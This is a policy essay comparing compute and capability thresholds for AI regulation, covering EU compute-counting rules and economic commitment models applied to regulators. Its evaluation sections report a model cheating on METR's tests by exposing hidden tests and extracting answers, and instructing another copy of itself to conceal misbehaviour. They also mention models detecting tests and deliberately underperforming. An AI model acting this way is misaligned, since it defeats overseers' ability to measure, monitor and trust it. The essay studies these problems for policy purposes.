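Hooker's own proposal is also relative, but it doesn't rely on compute alone. She would direct scrutiny at the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures of risk and performance. This should track danger more closely than a line based on size. But a developer couldn't tell where its model ranked until the regulator had the year's reports, and anyone checking the result would need the scores of all the other models.

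The last remedy is to adjust each model's compute for the quality of its methods. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some reference date. If a model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its developer's methods are nine times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP would cover the model, even though its raw compute is well below that number.

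In theory this corrects the drift at its source for each model, but someone has to supply the multiplier, here nine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from algorithmic improvements depends heavily on scale. At the performance of models trained with about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together gave a gain of about eight times, while its estimate at the scale of recent large models is several thousand times over about a decade. A multiplier measured at one scale can therefore be badly wrong at another.

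Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute for now. Experts had not agreed on which performance measure to use or when in a model's life to apply it. A measure based on loss would be smooth but a poor guide to real-world abilities. If the measure were based on benchmarks, a developer could make its model deliberately underperform on the tests. Developers can't know a model's effective compute before training it, and checking the figure may require details of their methods that they want to keep from competitors. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was more useful inside companies, which have the necessary data.

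Effective compute also lacks much of what made raw compute attractive. To measure how efficient a developer's methods are, a regulator has to test how well the resulting model performs. Once it has done that properly, it has direct evidence of the model's capabilities and little need to convert the results back into FLOP.

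## Who can tell whether a threshold has been crossed?

Heim and Koessler list as an advantage of training compute that outsiders can verify it, but only some outsiders can. A developer can count its own compute fairly well, and a regulator with the power to demand records can check the count. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm part of it, while the public usually has to guess. Capability scores are easier to find because developers and testers publish many of them, but the same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester measures.

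### Counting from the model and from the chips

The European Commission (2025) described two ways of estimating training compute in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and it accepts either.

A developer can start from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D.

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of learning. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

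C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure. That puts the model at nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one.

This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models consist of many parts and use only a few at a time, a design called mixture of experts. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is about 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Someone who put the advertised trillion into the formula would get 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold.

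The other way is to start from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U.

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually reach. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

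Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, U. Suppose that Saltmarsh, the hypothetical developer of Kestrel, did the main training run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, over 87 days (7.5 million seconds). The run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, but it would have taken 4.5 × 10^25 at 30 per cent and 7.5 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. Saltmarsh can find out from its logs which figure is right, but someone who knows only the number of chips and the dates can't.

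### What goes into the total

Anyone using either formula must decide which compute to include. The European Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it then lists particular cases.

| Computation | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own later training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
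| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

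*Source: European Commission.*

Under these rules, a small model's total doesn't include the compute that went into its larger teacher, which settles the question Epoch AI had raised about distillation. This makes counting easier, since a developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model, but it also leaves out a large part of what made the small model good.

Some of the other choices let a developer move a model across the threshold without changing it. Suppose a developer uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for training. It also uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate two trillion tokens of training data, and keeps the best tenth. Generating the data takes only forward passes, so it uses about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. If it publishes all the data for anyone to use, the total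 drops back to 9.2 × 10^24.

It also matters who does the training. When the original provider trains a model further, the extra compute counts toward the model's total for as long as the model exists. Under the Commission's indicative test, another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute to modify the model. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is more than the European threshold, without becoming responsible for the result under this test.

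The Commission requires a provider's estimate to be accurate, in the provider's own best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A report of 8 × 10^24 is therefore consistent with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold of 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. Kestrel, at 8 × 10^25, is well above that range. But if California accepted the same margin, Saltmarsh's figure would be consistent with a total just over the state's threshold of 10^26.

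The exact method of counting compute matters most for companies close to the threshold, which are also the ones with a reason to dispute the count. Heim and Koessler thought the method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They are right about the largest models, since a 30 per cent error makes no difference to a model at ten times the threshold. Post-training has made the counting problem worse. Under the Commission's general principle, the compute a model uses on its attempts during reinforcement learning would seem to count, but the formula 6 · P · D leaves it out when D covers only the pre-training text.

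The rules may also change. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

### What a cloud provider can confirm

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Heim and Koessler argue that such a company could verify how much compute a developer used without revealing trade secrets. It would not have to look at the training data or the model's design.

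A cloud company knows N, L and H from its own records. Multiplying them gives a ceiling on the run's compute, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. For Kestrel's main run the ceiling is 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26, so the cloud company could not confirm from rental records alone that Saltmarsh was under it. If Saltmarsh had rented the same chips for only 30 days, the ceiling would have been 5.2 × 10^25, and the company could have confirmed that the run stayed below the threshold.

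To give more than a ceiling on the computing power used for training, the cloud company has to know how busy the chips were and what they were used for. A customer may use the same chips for the final training run, for failed experiments and for serving its own users, and under the European guidelines only some of this counts. Separating these uses takes the developer's help, or much closer monitoring than customers may accept. A cloud company also has data only on its own chips, so it cannot give the total if a developer splits its training between two suppliers or owns its data centres.

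The US executive order, since revoked, partly addressed this by requiring reports on large computing clusters as well as on large training runs. A cluster is easier to find than a training run because it has to be built and stays in one place, but its size indicates only what the owner could train.

### What the regulator and the public see

Under European law, the regulator is better placed than anyone but the developer to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. A provider must estimate the model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was estimated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life. The provider must also keep technical documentation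 of computing resources and energy consumption, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request.

An official with access to a developer's records can calculate a training run's compute from the model's parameter and token counts, calculate it again from the chip logs, and check whether the results agree. To hide a large run, the developer would have to falsify all of these records and its energy figures consistently, which is possible but would involve a lot of people.

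Undeclared training runs are harder to check than declared ones, because officials can't ask for the logs of a run they have never heard of. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla discuss how hard it is to verify both kinds. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes some of the ways the AI Office might hear of an undeclared run, including a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

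The AI Office has had technical discussions with providers since 2025, according to the European Commission, but it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

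The public has much less information. For an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, anyone can do the multiplication, because Meta published both numbers. Digital Magazin notes that for closed models there are only estimates, with no official exact figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published a training-compute figure for any of their leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can estimate training compute from reports about data centres and release dates, but the results are rough, as they were for GPT-5.

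Even AI companies may not know whether a threshold has been crossed. Under the Commission's one-third test for modified models, a company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took may use a third of the legal threshold instead.

The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their models' training content, but compliance is patchy. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have had a legal reason, since one summary can cover two models if one is built on the other, but outsiders could not tell whether Luna and Sol were related in this way.

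The European Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. The list shows which side of the line a model falls on, but not by how much or why. Mondaq notes that the Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions, so outsiders cannot judge whether it picked the right ones.

A regulator with access can therefore check a model's compute in principle, but the figure isn't public. A citizen who suspects that a closed model has crossed 10^26 has no good way to find out.

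### One set of results, three time horizons

With capability thresholds the public often has a score to look at. The difficulty is in knowing what the score means.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

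METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A law that applied to any model with a time horizon above 50 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol if the tester counted cheating as failure, but cover it if the tester counted cheating as success or excluded the attempts that involved it. All three results come from the same test runs. When METR excluded those attempts, it lost all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

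None of the treatments is obviously wrong. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know whether a model can do the work honestly. But if we are worried about hacking, a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of that ability, and scoring it zero hides this. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is probably sound, but an outsider can't repeat it just by reading a number.

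### One model, two scores

The choice of harness mattered in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that passes the model each game state, sends back its moves and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

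| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*Source: ARC Prize.*

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it moves. Astra would cross a 50 per cent threshold at every effort setting in the Provider Adapter harness, but in the Standard harness it would cross at high effort and not at medium. Regulators would not set a threshold for solving puzzles, but tests of hacking or biology also need a harness and an effort setting, and there is no reason to expect their scores to be unaffected by those choices.

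OpenAI had already found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on this benchmark with similar features switched on (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When it launched Astra, the company advertised the 99.9 per cent score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large jump.

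ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things, and now publishes both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. For judging danger, the higher score is arguably more relevant, since an attacker will use whatever software gets the most out of a model. But a regulator who relies on that score has to keep up with the best available harness, and a model could cross the threshold a year after release because somebody wrote better software for it.

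Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a carefully measured score may not reflect what they do in ordinary use.

### Who runs the tests, and who decides

A company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own framework. Outside testers may contribute evidence, but on the company's terms. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

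METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it accepts that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Without this disclosure, a reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" could easily have assumed that METR was free to publish bad news.

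In the EU, the Commission makes the final decision, but it depends on the provider for much of the evidence. A provider that contests its classification submits benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished, and the Commission weighs these together with the compute figure. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model from the strict class.

The Act's capability standard moves with the frontier, so someone has to compare each new model with its rivals. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how unreliable such comparisons can be if the harnesses differ. The Commission has acknowledged that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and says the AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary.

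### Embedded evaluators and audits

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a company over a long period, with access to its internal systems. They would see things that a tester with a few weeks of access would not, such as training logs, early versions of a model and records of what it did when staff used it.

METR's evaluation gives a reason for embedding evaluators in AI companies. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents. In some, the model had instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would be more worried if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. METR argues that a test shortly before release cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that evades monitoring, because that requires deep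 access to the company's systems. An embedded evaluator could look for incidents directly instead of relying on the company to report them.

With the same access, an evaluator could answer most questions about compute by reading utilisation from the logs. The access would not by itself allow the evaluator to share the answers with anyone. If embedded staff work under an agreement like METR's, the public would learn only what the company lets them publish.

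A mandatory audit, such as the one Illinois has adopted, is better in this respect because the law can set the schedule, give the auditor access to records and specify who receives the report. For compute, the audit could resemble a financial one, with chip logs in place of bank statements. The analogy is weaker for capability because there is no agreed standard for the correct time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, as there is for a correct balance sheet. An auditor could still check whether the developer ran the promised tests with the promised harness and effort setting, and whether it reported the bad runs as well as the good ones.

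### Easier to check or closer to the danger

Compute is easier to monitor than capability, though its advantage is smaller than people often assume. Once a regulator has written down what counts, two honest people with the same records should get similar totals, and the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance leaves room for dispute only near the threshold. By contrast, METR's highest and lowest capability estimates for one model differ by a factor of more than 20. But the public can't properly check either measure, because it can't see the chip logs behind a closed model's compute and usually can't see the test runs behind a capability score.

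Capability thresholds track risk more tightly than compute thresholds do. An official could confirm Kestrel's 8 × 10^25 FLOP exactly and still not know whether it can break into a hospital's network. A hacking test would measure that directly, even if Saltmarsh and the official then argued over the test harness.

A regulator can make a compute threshold a better guide to ability, or a capability threshold easier to check, but either change gives up some of that threshold's main advantage. Including the teacher's compute in a distilled model's total would make the total a better guide to ability, but many developers could no longer calculate it. A law could specify the test, the harness, the effort setting and the treatment of cheating for a capability threshold. Any qualified tester with access to the model could then check the result, but it would show how the model performs under those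 conditions, and an attacker could choose others.

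## Why would it help a regulator to be checked?

Whether others can trust a government to apply its own rules partly determines how much tightness it should give up for a threshold that is easier to check. If it could bind itself completely, outsiders would gain nothing by watching it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to central banks and inflation. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, though a few recent papers deal with AI directly.

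### A good plan that nobody believes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there. But once people have built them, the government's best choice is to put up expensive dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for flood defences that would have been unnecessary if people had believed it would refuse to provide them. The government makes the best choice at each moment, but ends up worse off than if it had committed itself in advance. A law against building on the plain would have solved the problem.

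Their other example is patents, where the government faces the opposite temptation. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. But if a government were known for allowing this, there would soon be few new inventions.

Both are cases of time inconsistency. A government with discretion chooses whatever seems best at the time, while one that commits is bound by an earlier plan. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as providing no guarantees about the government's future behaviour. Kydland and Prescott's case for commitment holds even if officials know exactly how the economy works and everyone agrees on the goal. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* applies the idea to taxation and to prudential regulation (the supervision of banks' financial safety).

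### The cost of discretion

Inflation is the standard example because the loss is easy to calculate. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire and produce more. A central bank that wants higher output is tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect.

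Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, use a simple model of this. Without its random shocks, output is

y = π − x,

where y is output relative to its normal level, π is inflation and x is the wage growth that people agreed on, which equals the inflation they expected. Society's loss each year is

L = ½[(x − π)² + (y − ȳ)² + π²].

The terms are the losses from wages that turn out wrong, from output that differs from the desired level ȳ, and from inflation.

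Under discretion, the bank takes expected inflation, x, as given and picks the inflation rate with the smallest loss, which is π = (2x + ȳ)/3. If people expect zero inflation, the bank will choose ȳ/3, so they will be wrong. People's expectations are correct only if x = ȳ. Inflation is then ȳ, and output is no higher than normal because nobody is surprised. The loss is ½(ȳ² + ȳ²) = ȳ².

Under commitment, people believe whatever the bank announces, so π = x and output is again normal. The loss is ½(ȳ² + π²), which falls to its minimum of ȳ²/2 when inflation is zero. Discretion doubles this minimum loss without raising output.

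With ȳ = 3 per cent, the results are these:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A surprise when people expect zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Discretion, once people have caught on | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

*Calculated from the loss formula of Atkeson and colleagues.*

The middle row is tempting because it has the lowest loss of the three, but the bank can't achieve that loss twice if people are paying attention.

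That gives the bank a reason to behave even without a binding law. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that reputation can partly replace formal rules when the bank and the public deal with each other repeatedly. In their example, the outcome falls between the results of discretion and the ideal rule, and it is closer to discretion the less the bank cares about the future.

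In the numbers above, a surprise gains the bank 1.5 once. If people then never trust it again, it loses 4.5 in every later year. Let β be the weight the bank puts on next year relative to this year. It resists temptation if

1.5 ≤ 4.5 · β/(1 − β),

which means that β must be at least 1/4. Even a fairly impatient bank would pass that test. But the calculation assumes that the public sees the breach at once.

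### Why it matters that people can see

Atkeson and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared the instruments a central bank can use to influence inflation. A bank can fix the exchange rate, which anyone can look up. Or it can aim for a certain growth rate of the money supply, but the public sees only the resulting growth, which also reflects accidents in the financial system. If growth is high, people can't tell whether the bank cheated or was unlucky.

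An instrument is tighter if inflation varies less around the level the bank aimed for. In the model, random variation with variance σ² adds 1.5σ² to the expected loss, whichever instrument it comes from. A bank that can commit to a rule should therefore pick the tighter instrument. Whether people can see what the bank does makes no difference, because the bank cannot deviate from its rule.

If the bank can't commit, it needs another reason to keep its word. The public can respond to a breach by expecting high inflation for a while, which leaves everyone with the poor results of discretion. Atkeson and colleagues prove that, in this case, an observable instrument gives better results than an equally tight one that people can't observe.

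Suppose a bank uses money growth and keeps inflation below the discretionary level. The future must be worse for the bank after high inflation than after low inflation, or nothing would deter it from inflating more. But high inflation sometimes happens by accident, so even an honest bank will sometimes face the worse future.

If the bank instead uses the exchange rate and aims for the same average inflation, the public can reward the promised rate with the best future that was possible before and punish any other rate with the worst. This deters the bank from breaking its promise at least as strongly as before, because it would now lose the whole difference between those futures rather than just change the odds of each. The average result is also better, because a bank that keeps its promise always gets the best future.

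In the model, the public has to punish the bank for high readings even though everyone knows it never cheats. If people excused high readings because they trusted the bank, it would no longer have any reason to stay honest.

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the public punishes any reading more than 1.645 standard deviations above the promised level. An honest bank will exceed that line 5 per cent of the time. Over 20 readings, the chance of at least one undeserved punishment is 64 per cent. A higher line spares more honest banks but misses more breaches:

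| Punishment line, in standard deviations | Honest bank punished | Breach of one standard deviation punished | Breach of two standard deviations punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 37% |

With an instrument that people can observe directly, the first column of percentages would be zero and the others 100.

A regulator that judges companies from noisy tests has the same difficulty. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when a regulator with a finite number of test samples can keep out every AI provider that breaks a rule without excluding any that comply. It assumes providers are rational and considers them one at a time, so it doesn't cover companies that coordinate.

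The theorem has limits that matter for AI. It compares instruments of equal tightness, and Atkeson and colleagues note that a hidden instrument is still better if it is tight enough. They also find that if the public learns the truth after a delay and the bank cares enough about the future, the delay does no harm and an observable instrument has no advantage.

For a less patient bank, the delay can matter a lot. Suppose that the public needs k extra years to discover a surprise, learns nothing in the meantime, and the bank can repeat the surprise each year until then. In the example without shocks, the condition for restraint becomes

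β^(k+1) ≥ 1/4.

β must be at least 0.25 with no delay, 0.5 with a one-year delay, and about 0.71 with a three-year delay. Prompt disclosure would most restrain officials who may soon be out of office.

As evidence, Atkeson and colleagues point out that developed countries mostly use interest rates to run monetary policy, while countries with weaker financial markets have tended to use exchange rates. People can observe interest rates, which rank highest in the model. This pattern fits the theory, but countries may have had other reasons for their choices, which the paper doesn't test.

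### How much discretion to leave

The example so far has been a central bank that knows nothing the public doesn't. In practice, officials often have useful private information, and a rule that ignores it wastes it. But officials who are allowed to act on private information can also use it as an excuse. A central bank could claim every year that conditions call for a little extra inflation.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that under fairly general conditions the best arrangement is for a legislature only to cap inflation and let the central bank do as it likes below the cap. An earlier economist had expected the best arrangement to be complicated, with the bank's freedom in one year depending on what it had claimed in previous years.

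The loss in their main example is

L = ½[(U + x − π)² + (π − θ)²].

Here U + x − π is unemployment, and U measures how strong the temptation is. The number θ is the inflation rate that would suit current conditions if unemployment didn't matter, and only the bank knows it. Suppose that U is 1.5 and that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 4. The formula then gives these results:

| Arrangement | Inflation the bank chooses | Average inflation | Expected loss |
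|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 3.79 |
| Full discretion | −0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.58 |
| Cap of 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 3.00 |

The cap does better than either extreme. When θ is low, the bank wants low inflation and can adjust freely. When θ is high, or the bank says it is, the cap limits inflation, and because people know this, they expect less of it. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be. In this example, once U reaches 4, the best policy is to fix inflation at zero and ignore the bank's information.

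A more elaborate scheme can reward restraint today with a better future only by threatening a worse one otherwise, and in this model a worse future hurts the whole of society. Athey and colleagues show that this usually isn't worth it, but a more complicated rule can be better if the private information has an unusual distribution, or if the public later gets a fairly accurate signal of what the bank knew. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information* (Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, 2014) studies an economy in which expected future inflation affects the present. There the best arrangement does depend on history, and the bank doesn't permanently lose all its discretion.

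An AI regulator's private information would include confidential test results. If the regulator is mainly tempted to be lenient, the equivalent of an inflation cap is a minimum level of strictness, which it could exceed but not go below. In the EU, a rule modelled on the cap would keep the Commission's power to add models below the compute threshold to the strict class, but remove its power to release models above the threshold from that class. Some harmless models would then stay in the strict class, which is worth accepting only if the Commission is strongly tempted to release dangerous ones.

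This is an analogy, and it works only if we know which way the regulator is tempted.

### Letting a finished model through

The flood-plain problem arises for AI when a government threatens to block unsafe models. Suppose, using invented figures again for Saltmarsh and Kestrel, that Kestrel would bring its users and Saltmarsh $300 million in benefits. Safety work that can only be done during training would cost $50 million and reduce the expected harm to others from $200 million to $20 million. The government announces that it will block any model whose developer skipped this work.

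If Saltmarsh believes the threat, it does the work, and society gains 300 − 20 − 50 = $230 million. If Saltmarsh skips the work, the government must choose between blocking a finished model, which gains nothing, and releasing it, which gains 300 − 200 = $100 million. A government that weighs costs and benefits at that point will release it. Saltmarsh can predict this, so it skips the work, and society ends up $130 million worse off than if the government had been able to commit to its threat.

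Reputation can also help the government hold firm. If it gives way, and other developers see this and stop doing safety work, the government gains $100 million once but loses $130 million on each later model. It holds firm if the weight it puts on the next case is at least 100/230, or about 0.43.

A well-meaning government faces this problem only with moderately dangerous models. If Kestrel's expected harm were $400 million, blocking it would be better even after training, so the threat would be believable without any commitment. A government would release such a model only if it underestimated the harm or was under pressure to ignore it.

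Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes where such pressure could come from. Policymakers often can't learn what harm a technology does until people use it widely, and by then the industry may be powerful enough to prevent regulation. He calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group. An industry's power depends on how much money it has, how many votes its workers and suppliers represent, where those voters live and how sympathetic the public is. He cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

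Callander's chapter is a short essay without a formal model or data on AI companies, so it shows how a government could lose control but not how likely that is. His problem also differs from Kydland and Prescott's, in which the government could refuse to build the dams but no longer wants to. Callander's policymaker has lost the power to regulate despite still wanting to. Making the decision visible may do less against this kind of pressure. Callander points out that politicians can ignore voters who don't know about an issue or won't change their vote over it, and a public waiver does a minister little harm if it doesn't change anyone's vote. He suggests giving authority to an independent agency before the industry grows strong, but warns that the industry may capture the agency too.

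Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this question formally in *Technology Speed Limits*, using an AI company as their example. The company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Both the company and the regulator learn about the dangers as the technology scales up and as time passes. The company is too eager to take risks, because it keeps a large share of the gains or doesn't bear all the harm. It may also know more than the regulator.

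Koh and Sanguanmoo study rules that perform as well as possible in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. One such rule is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company may scale in each period and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. The company pays nothing if it stays under the cap. If it chooses to scale more slowly than the cap allows, it probably knows something worrying, and the delay is good for society too.

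They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule of its kind that the regulator would never want to replace later. Under other rules, the regulator may lose the incentive to follow through as the technology grows, or the company may stop or continue in order to influence what the regulator does next. The cap avoids both problems because at every stage it is what the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology.

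This result is the closest parallel here between AI regulation and the inflation cap, and it's encouraging for simple limits. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator that cares only about society's welfare and can enforce the cap, so their theorem doesn't show that a cap protects against lobbying. The company in their model also makes no separate decision about safety work, so it can't make a threatened ban unattractive by neglecting safety, as Saltmarsh can. And their cap is adaptive, unlike a fixed compute threshold, so when the regulator raises it, outsiders need to know what the regulator learned to judge whether it had a good reason.

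### Tightening the rules once the money is spent

By analogy, the temptation in the patent example would lead an AI regulator to become too strict. Suppose that Saltmarsh spends $100 million to develop Kestrel and expects to earn $180 million from it under the current rules. After the launch, the government considers a new testing requirement that would cost Saltmarsh $120 million and benefit the public by $130 million. The requirement looks worthwhile, and Saltmarsh will keep Kestrel on the market, since earning $60 million is better than earning nothing.

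But if Saltmarsh had foreseen the requirement, it would have expected to lose $40 million overall and would not have trained Kestrel. The public would have had neither the tests nor the model. If Kestrel was worth having without the tests, the government would have done better to promise not to add them and keep its word.

For AI, however, such a promise could be dangerous, because a regulator may discover that a model can do something nobody expected, whereas a patent doesn't usually become more hazardous after the government grants it. If the government then tightens the rule, developers can't tell whether it has learned about a new danger or is taking advantage of money they have already spent. The government can reduce this doubt by saying beforehand which public facts would justify a change. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about the inflation cap, which may vary with public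 information but not with the bank's private information. The same condition would let a regulator move a compute threshold by a published formula, but not on an official's unexplained judgement that the threshold is out of date.

Some developers may want rules that are hard to change. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a case where two companies agree on a plan, but one can undermine the other by switching strategy at the last moment. Regulation can prevent this and so make their agreement believable, and both companies would be willing to give up something for it. The companies make these promises to each other, but regulation can only support them if the companies expect the government to keep applying it.

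### Few firms, changing governments and irreversible harm

The inflation models assume many wage-setters, each too small to influence policy. Frontier AI has a few large developers, and a single one can change what the government wants to do by building a popular model. A developer that fears stricter rules later can also bargain with the government for written assurances before it invests, which ordinary workers can't do with a central bank. But it can use the same access to negotiate a private exemption.

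The Saltmarsh example shows that time inconsistency doesn't require many small players, but having fewer players does change how people detect a breach. Everyone sees inflation when they go shopping. If a regulator lets Kestrel through despite poor test results, both the regulator and Saltmarsh have reasons to keep quiet, so other developers may never find out. If the regulator unexpectedly tightens the rules, Saltmarsh has a strong reason to complain publicly. Outside checking therefore matters more for leniency than for unexpected tightening.

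A compute threshold only partly lets outsiders check the regulator, because rivals and the public usually don't know a closed model's compute and so can't tell whether the regulator ignored a breach. The regulator could help by publishing each exemption with its reasons, even if it kept the exact compute figure secret. Rivals would then know about each exception, though they still couldn't detect a false claim that a model was below the threshold.

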